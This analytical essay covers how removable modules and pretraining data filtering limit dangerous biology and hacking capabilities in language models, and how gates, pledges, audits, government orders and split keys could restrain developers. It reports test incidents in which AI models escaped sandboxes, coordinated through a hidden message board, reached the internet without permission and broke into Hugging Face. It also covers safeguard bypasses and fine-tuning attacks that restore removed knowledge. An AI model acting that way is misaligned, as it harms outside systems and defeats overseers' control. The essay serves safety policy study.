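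The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions. On a harder version of the test, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, filtering lowered the score less than circuit breaking did. Circuit breaking, like RMU, is applied to a finished model and disrupts its internal state when it processes dangerous text. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology in the filtered models.

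They then tried to train the knowledge back in, using biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, hundreds of times as much text as Roland and colleagues gave their attacker. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it soon undid circuit breaking. Unlearning and REX had also lost much of their effect after training on harmless text, so filtering appears to remove knowledge that the other methods partly hide.

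O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect obtaining good training text to be the main obstacle. Making the WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000, and a collection of really dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. But that figure includes the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, and much of the background reading is in published papers.

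### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic ran a similar experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filter targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At what they call a medium model size, it lowered the score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, they express this as the share of the model's lead over guessing that disappeared:

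reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Filtering caused no significant drop in performance on general exams, code or prose. However, the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to remove, since its answers to questions about it were already close to guesses. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 answers 83% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and a filter might have a much larger or much smaller effect on a model that knows this much. Chen and colleagues left for future work the question of how much of the knowledge an attacker could recover by fine-tuning the model or putting material in the prompt.

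Companies may know more about filtering than they publish. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biology from the training data of its open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the leading companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Her colleague Kyle O'Brien welcomed Anthropic's results but wrote that it was hard to reconcile the positive findings with negative ones from OpenAI. So even for biology, where the evidence for filtering is strongest, it isn't clear how well filtering works on the largest models.

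### Knowledge tests and real attacks

These studies measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and the GRAM experiments measured how well a model predicts the text of scientific papers. Both are imperfect measures even of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. They also taught models false biology, hoping to make the ignorance last longer, but this often raised the scores. They suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions. To reduce such effects, they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

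Developers judge cybersecurity differently. OpenAI reserves its Critical rating for models that, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and devise new attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic write that they were most worried by Claude Mythos Preview's ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat and has since moved to simulated attacks with many steps.

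Some outside testers use real products. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model is given a goal, such as defeating a security barrier, in current software or hardware with no planted flaws. Astra achieved 63% of the easy goals, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Module studies can't yet show how switching off a module affects a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Roland and colleagues' models were so small that they would probably fail to break into a network even with the cybersecurity module on. To find out, researchers would have to build such a module into a model that is already good at attacks, then test it with the module on and off.

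The gap also exists in biology, though it is smaller. O'Brien and colleagues note that causing real harm might require a model to use tools or interpret images as well as recall facts. A model that can't name a laboratory technique is presumably less useful to an attacker, but a score on factual questions doesn't measure how much the model could help someone whose experiment keeps failing.

### Where the hacking skill came from

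How well developers could isolate cybersecurity skill in a removable module depends on how models acquire it. If it comes from special training on security tasks, the developer knows which tasks those are and could keep what the model learns from them separate. If it comes from general training in programming, removing it could also remove much of the programming ability that customers pay for.

The developers' documents from 2026 attribute dangerous capabilities mostly to general training and less to special training. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article that attributes the model's skills to training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. Outsiders would find this hard to check. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests, as a guess made without inside information, that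 the skills came from explicit reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and the training rewards its successes.

OpenAI's models allow a better comparison because the company released general and specialised versions. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had extra training in finding unknown flaws and chaining exploits, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding serious flaws and judging their severity. However, OpenAI concluded that the improvement was not enough to reach its Critical threshold. Less than a month later, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, became the first to reach it.

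Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, the V8 exploit test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. When OpenAI first warned that Astra might be Critical, it described significant advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity" together. That fits the view that the two abilities grow together, though it doesn't rule out that Astra's training included security exercises.

Special training still adds something. On a test of finding flaws in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of them and Astra 32%, as reported in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). An earlier pair of models shows a larger difference. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives scores on ExploitGym of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 25.95% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. On CyberGym, another security test, the gap was only 85.6% to 81.8%. Since the specialised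 models also refuse less, some of the gain may be willingness rather than skill. (OpenAI later rebuilt its version of ExploitGym, so these scores aren't comparable with those of its newer models.)

A module or a set of private experts could hold what special training adds, but a public model as capable as Astra would still have most of the ability without it. A developer whose model can write exploits could use a module to reserve the last improvement for approved users, but this is unlikely to make the public model harmless.

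### Rebuilding what was removed

Even if knowledge is cleanly removed from a model, the model might regain the capability by looking up what it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models lacked the knowledge on their own, but did well when given the relevant abstract in the prompt, much like the unfiltered models. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstract. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the text.

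The test was deliberately easy, with questions that had to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. It shows that a filtered model can still understand a text about viruses. Combining dozens of papers into a workable plan is harder, and a model that lacks the background knowledge may do it badly.

O'Brien and colleagues add that if dangerous information is easy to find with a search tool, an attacker could use the tool directly, so the model would add little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact, but less so when the attacker struggles to understand the papers, because language models explain difficult papers well.

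A reader of Roland and colleagues' forum post raised a broader version of the objection, asking whether GRAM is still useful once models can learn continually and derive missing knowledge for themselves. The reply dealt mainly with knowledge supplied in the prompt. An attacker might have to feed in millions of tokens of virology text, which would take computing power that a model with built-in knowledge would not need. On a hosted model, the developer can also monitor the material and intervene before the model produces dangerous instructions.

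Both parts of the reply have some merit, but monitoring works only while the developer runs the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can paste in papers unobserved. Monitoring also brings back the problem that led to gates, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may upload the same papers. Supplying papers in the prompt will probably also get cheaper as models process long prompts more efficiently.

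If a hosted model learned continually by updating its shared weights from users' sessions, virology that one approved laboratory had discussed might become available to every user. The developer could avoid this by storing what the model learns from each customer in a separate module.

A model can probably rebuild missing knowledge more easily in software than in biology. Even if it has never read about a certain kind of exploit, it can run a program, see how it crashes and try again within seconds, learning from each attempt without reference material. In biology, the equivalent feedback comes from laboratory experiments that can take days.

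A hosted model's ability to use supplied text can even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without dual-use knowledge and connect it to a restricted database when an approved user asks. The database would be the removable component, which the developer could correct without retraining the model and disconnect as soon as an approval ended. This works only for knowledge that someone can write down, and approved users might get shallower answers than a model that had learned the subject would give.

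### Deciding which text is dangerous

Filters and modules both need someone to decide which documents are dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this question by targeting whatever the WMDP test covers, and they say that real developers would face difficult borderline cases. Running the filter is easier, since theirs used less than 1% of the computation that training did and took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

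Chen and colleagues' experience shows that choosing a classifier is hard. They had no labelled examples of harmful documents, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless ones, then tested several classifiers on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, while a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used the small model for a first pass and tried adding Sonnet as a second check.

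The two-step filter failed, as the model trained on its output scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained without filtering. The small classifier worked on its own. Chen and colleagues think the invented documents may have differed too much from real ones. A developer relying on the F1 scores would have chosen the worse filter and found out only after training a model.

Labels that are too broad remove useful knowledge. In the final phase of O'Brien and colleagues' training, the keyword list caught 9.36% of the documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of those. The stricter filter, which used only the keyword list, therefore removed a lot of text that the classifier labelled harmless. The paper's claim of no measurable loss applies to abilities outside biology. In Anthropic's experiments, an aggressive filter reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and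 biology first, and REX's models likewise lost much of their score in medicine.

If a harmless paper goes into a module instead of being filtered out, approved users still benefit from it. GRAM also performed better than filtering when half the labels were missing. But a doctor without approval still can't get the neighbouring knowledge they need.

For exploits, it's unclear what the labels should cover. Step-by-step attack guides are easy to recognise, but public bug reports also describe how programs fail, patches show where the flaws were, and operating systems textbooks explain how memory works. If a developer labels only the attack guides, the model can still learn most of what goes into writing an exploit from the other material, but labelling all of it would put a large part of software engineering behind the gate.

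### How separable each type looks

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents. In their view, it works less well for propensities, meaning tendencies such as using toxic language or going along with harmful requests, because these don't depend on precise facts. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

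Skill at finding flaws has features of both knowledge and propensities. It requires precision, as knowledge does, but models seem to learn it from a very broad range of material, so for the purpose of removal it resembles a propensity. The ratings in the table are judgements from the studies so far. The low rating for general hacking skill is based on how models appear to learn it, because the removal experiments did not include realistic attacks.

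| Type of capability | How separable it looks | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private facts, such as customer records or invented biographies | High, if the shared part of the model never trains on them | Good, from direct tests on small models |
| Specialised knowledge, such as the details of dangerous viruses | Fairly high before or during training; much lower once the model has learned it | Moderate: several studies, but on models with up to 6.9 billion weights, using questions or text prediction |
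| Practical help with experiments, such as finding out why one failed | Uncertain, because it combines specialised facts with general reasoning | Weak: the removal studies did not test it |
| Extra hacking skill from special training | Probably high, since the developer can confine that training to a separate model or part | Moderate: specialised models exist, but their developer supplied most of the comparisons |
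| General skill at finding and exploiting flaws | Low, without a large loss of programming ability | Weak and indirect: developers' accounts and comparisons between general-purpose models |
| Propensities, such as toxic language | Low with data filtering | Moderate: a few studies with mixed results |

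## Does a gate bind the developer that built it?

A gate binds its developer only if someone else holds a key that the developer needs. Under today's approval programmes, a developer can approve itself, so only its own intentions restrain it, and developers have a mixed record of keeping to such intentions.

### A pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, drops that commitment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

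One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that it had found it hard to tell when a model crosses a threshold. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

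The company also argued that it could not meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report from the research institute RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as currently impossible and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act before its models reached the point where those requirements applied, but it found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

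Competition makes the problem worse. If Anthropic paused and its rivals did not, it would fall behind, and it believes less careful companies might then lead. Williams and Freund report another justification, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

The pledge had always been weaker than it sounded. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people seem to have missed the exception, which was in a footnote. One reader, replying to the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy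 did bind the company.

Still, the promise had real effects. To meet its own standard, Anthropic built classifiers against chemical and biological weapons and activated a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Version 3.0 keeps Anthropic's existing safeguards but drops the commitment that could have stopped the company later.

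Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest revision to a commitment that the company would not follow. That is a fair defence of the revision, but it also implies that the pledge offered outsiders little protection. In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The company sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

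A joint promise among competitors could ease a developer's worry about falling behind, but only if it bound all of them. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

### What a record adds

Suppose a developer has confined a model's ability to write exploits to a module that is off by default, and the developer also controls who is approved to use it. A manager wants a security test finished by Friday, and the approval procedure would delay it. If the manager is senior enough, someone will open the gate. For the company itself, a gate like this is a promise to follow the approval procedure, with a record of when the gate was opened.

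One person has to approve opening the gate and another may have to load the module, and either can refuse, ask questions or complain to the board. The logs also provide a useful record of who opened the gate and when. By contrast, an engineer with an unfiltered copy of an ordinary model needs nobody's help, and an investigator may find no trace of what the engineer did with it.

A record can restrain the company, and not just its staff, only if it reaches someone outside and the company cannot edit it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes preventing dangerous use within the company. One of its goals is a central record of all critical development work, which AI would search for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. This could expose an employee who secretly misused a model, but it would do less to restrain Anthropic's management, which would control the record.

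Someone also has to act on what the record shows. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the people who saw the warning signs did not stop the work.

### Tests without the customers' safeguards

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers that stop customers from doing high-risk security work, because these safeguards would have hidden some of the ability it wanted to measure (OpenAI, 2026).

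OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that other protections for customers were missing. The table shows the main safeguards and what OpenAI reported afterwards. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.

| Safeguard | During the July tests | What OpenAI found or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of security requests | Reduced on purpose | Expanded training to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible |
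| Classifiers and automatic review of the model's actions | Off | Automatic review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions |
| ChatGPT's system prompt and harness | Not in use | Using them can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold |
| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Not running on these tests | Now compulsory for tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools |
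| Isolation from the internet | On, but the models got through it using unknown flaws | More isolated sandboxes and tighter network controls |

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitors during the investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour involved.

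OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, but those leading the response did not know how significant the message board was. They fixed the faults they knew about, and the tests resumed.

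A second approval before the tests probably would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI had checked the test environment and thought it was secure, so another signatory would likely have agreed. Requiring a separate person's consent to restart the tests after the July outage might have made more difference, if someone had told that person about the signs from May.

OpenAI has since moved in this direction and is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a fail-closed rule for the company's own work. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the experimental model and restricted researchers' access to it. In a later update, OpenAI said it required its strictest security for work on Astra and all cyber-related work,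 and that many tasks remained paused until staff could move them to safer systems.

Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, in three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards and reached the internet because a contractor's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect behaviour this serious. It has added tests for such behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules.

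Anthropic also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). So a developer may pause even when no pledge requires it to. But Anthropic paused after the incidents and decided when to resume.

Any developer that measures dangerous abilities will need to run models without some of their safeguards. The gates it builds for customers can't cover that work, so internal testing needs its own controls on who may start a test, who can stop it and what the model can access.

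### When the government chose the customers

In June 2026, an outside authority did limit what two developers could do with their models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for federal agencies to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence.

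The order applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone.

Lutnick's letter cited powers to control new technologies essential to national security and rules meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence, but it did not say what the models had done to cause concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company believed officials had learned of a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version.

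Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former head of security at Facebook, also reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond what other public models already posed.

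On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable, the public version, stayed offline until 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Restoring Mythos first makes sense if vetting users matters more than filtering their requests, although ordinary customers had to wait longer for the safer product.

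OpenAI announced its own restriction on the same day. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a release limited, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose participation the company had shared with officials. O'Brien's Associated Press report, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), makes the stronger claim that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. There were about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name.

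OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It said that government control of access should not become the long-term default, because such control keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the restriction as the quickest way to a wider release. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's testing centre had evaluated it and the administration had approved a broad launch.

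Anthropic switched off its own models to obey a legal order because it feared penalties, while OpenAI agreed to a request. Neither case involved a technical gate, because both companies kept the weights and ran the servers, and their models needed nothing from the government to work.

The restrictions also did little to control the developers' own use. The directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees but not its American ones. The limits on Sol applied to OpenAI's customers, not to the internal tests in which Sol helped break into Hugging Face.

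A court could also remove this kind of key. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

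### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons offer a precedent for having someone else hold the technical key to a dangerous system. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent the soldiers guarding a weapon from arming it until distant commanders send the code.

The two-person rule applies the same caution to staff by forbidding anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Two officers must turn keys at the same time to launch a Minuteman missile, and the switches are too far apart for one person to operate both.

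An AI developer under similar restraint would host a model with an exploit-writing module that the developer could not switch on alone. The lock would still depend on how people managed the codes. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the unlocking codes on those missiles set to eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the Air Force made a lock meant to restrain it useless without removing the lock.

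The comparison with locks on warheads fails mainly because software is easy to copy. Inspectors can count warheads and notice when one is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A single readable copy will then run without the lock indefinitely. The developer also has readable weights from the start because it creates the model, whereas a missile crew never had an unlocked weapon of its own.

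A nuclear weapon can sit unused for decades, so a demanding authorisation procedure rarely delays anyone, but a security team may want to use an exploit-writing model hundreds of times a day. An outside key-holder could not examine every request and would have to approve projects or periods of use instead.

### Splitting the key

A developer can give outsiders a say over access to a dangerous module by encrypting it and dividing the decryption key among several parties. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key in this way in 1979. It can be set up so that any two of three holders must cooperate to recover the key, while a single holder learns nothing about it.

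Suppose the key is the number 5. The person setting up the system picks a secret random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

y = 5 + 3x

The developer receives the value at x = 1, which is 8. An auditor receives the value at x = 2, which is 11, and a regulator the value at x = 3, which is 14. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find that it meets x = 0 at 5. One point is not enough, because a line through it could meet x = 0 anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents a single share from revealing anything about the value at x = 0.

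Once the holders have agreed to unlock the module, the developer may be able to avoid asking them again. Their shares have to produce a key on some machine, and if the developer controls that machine, it can keep the key or the decrypted module. Confidential computing, with outsiders running the key servers, could prevent this by hiding the key and the module from the developer.

Someone would also have to make sure the developer kept no readable copy from training. Outsiders can check the copies the developer shows them but can't prove there are no others, so they would need to watch the training itself, or at least the transfer of the finished weights.

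### Storing the module elsewhere

If the developer had trained the model with GRAM, it could instead delete the virology module from its own systems and leave the only copy with a public laboratory. The developer would then lack the capability, and changing company policy would not restore it.

The module is useless without its core, so the laboratory would have to run the whole model or lend the module back to the developer for approved work. Running the whole model requires expensive chips and means protecting the developer's most valuable files, while lending the module gives the developer a chance to copy it. A laboratory that stored modules for several developers would also be an attractive target for thieves.

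The developer could train a replacement module, because it still has the data and the method. That would take far less computing than training a new model, though it would involve several people and leave records. So this design makes secret misuse harder but not impossible. It also works only for capabilities that a module can hold.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

Auditors normally hold no key. They examine what a company has done and report on it, so they can deter a breach but can't block one. What they find depends partly on who decides what they may examine. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page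 analysis gave outsiders a second account of the attack, but the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June fell outside that period.

Anthropic's revised policy has a similar limitation. An outside party checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. But an independent review of a risk report is required only for extremely capable models, and only if Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations that could do more. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

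Embedded evaluators would work inside the company and see models and tests as work progressed. Anthropic has promised the US government something close to this before major releases, with early access to models and safeguards, and with technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators. An evaluator at OpenAI in May might have recognised the message board as a serious problem. The evaluator would hold a real second key if company rules or the law also required their consent before a test could resume.

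Evaluators can become reluctant to upset colleagues they see every day, so someone other than the developer should pay them and decide how long they stay. Outside testers also make mistakes with models that lack safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test without cyber safeguards, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. OpenAI reported that its models had also been involved in an incident during the institute's tests.

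An evaluator with the power to stop a test is the most practical of these designs now, because it needs no new hardware and covers both general hacking skill and anything in a module. It still relies on the company to obey the evaluator's refusal. A split key could stop a company that disobeyed, but only once outsiders could verify that the company had kept no other copy.

### What an outside key-holder can do wrong

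An outside key-holder can cause damaging delays. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable for more than two weeks because of a technique that, in the company's tests, gave an attacker nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. A deadline for the key-holder's answer would help, but the designers would have to decide what happens if it passes without one. An overworked agency can block legitimate work if a missed deadline counts as refusal, but the gate no longer fails closed if it counts as consent.

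A key-holder can also favour some developers over others. If it has a grudge against one and a financial interest in another, it is a poor judge of which models are safe. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." O'Brien reports that the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and that Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Trump had also suggested that the government might own stakes in leading AI companies, and Altman confirmed in July that talks about a stake in OpenAI were continuing.

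Both companies wanted clearer rules. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, under rules that apply equally to all leading developers. OpenAI asked for a repeatable process. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make favouritism easier to challenge, though they would also add to the delay.

A government may also want the capability for itself. If its approval is necessary, it can refuse everyone else and keep an exploit-writing model for its own intelligence agencies. Dividing the key among more parties reduces this danger, but requiring more shares to open the gate makes legitimate use easier to block as well as misuse harder. If any k of n holders can open the gate, misuse requires k of them to agree, and any n − k + 1 of them can block all use by refusing.

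| Shares needed to open the gate | Holders who must collude to misuse it | Holders who can block it together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

These numbers mean little if the holders are not independent of each other. Altman said the approval of Sol had involved the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director. If each had held a share of a key, the three holders would all have worked for the same president.
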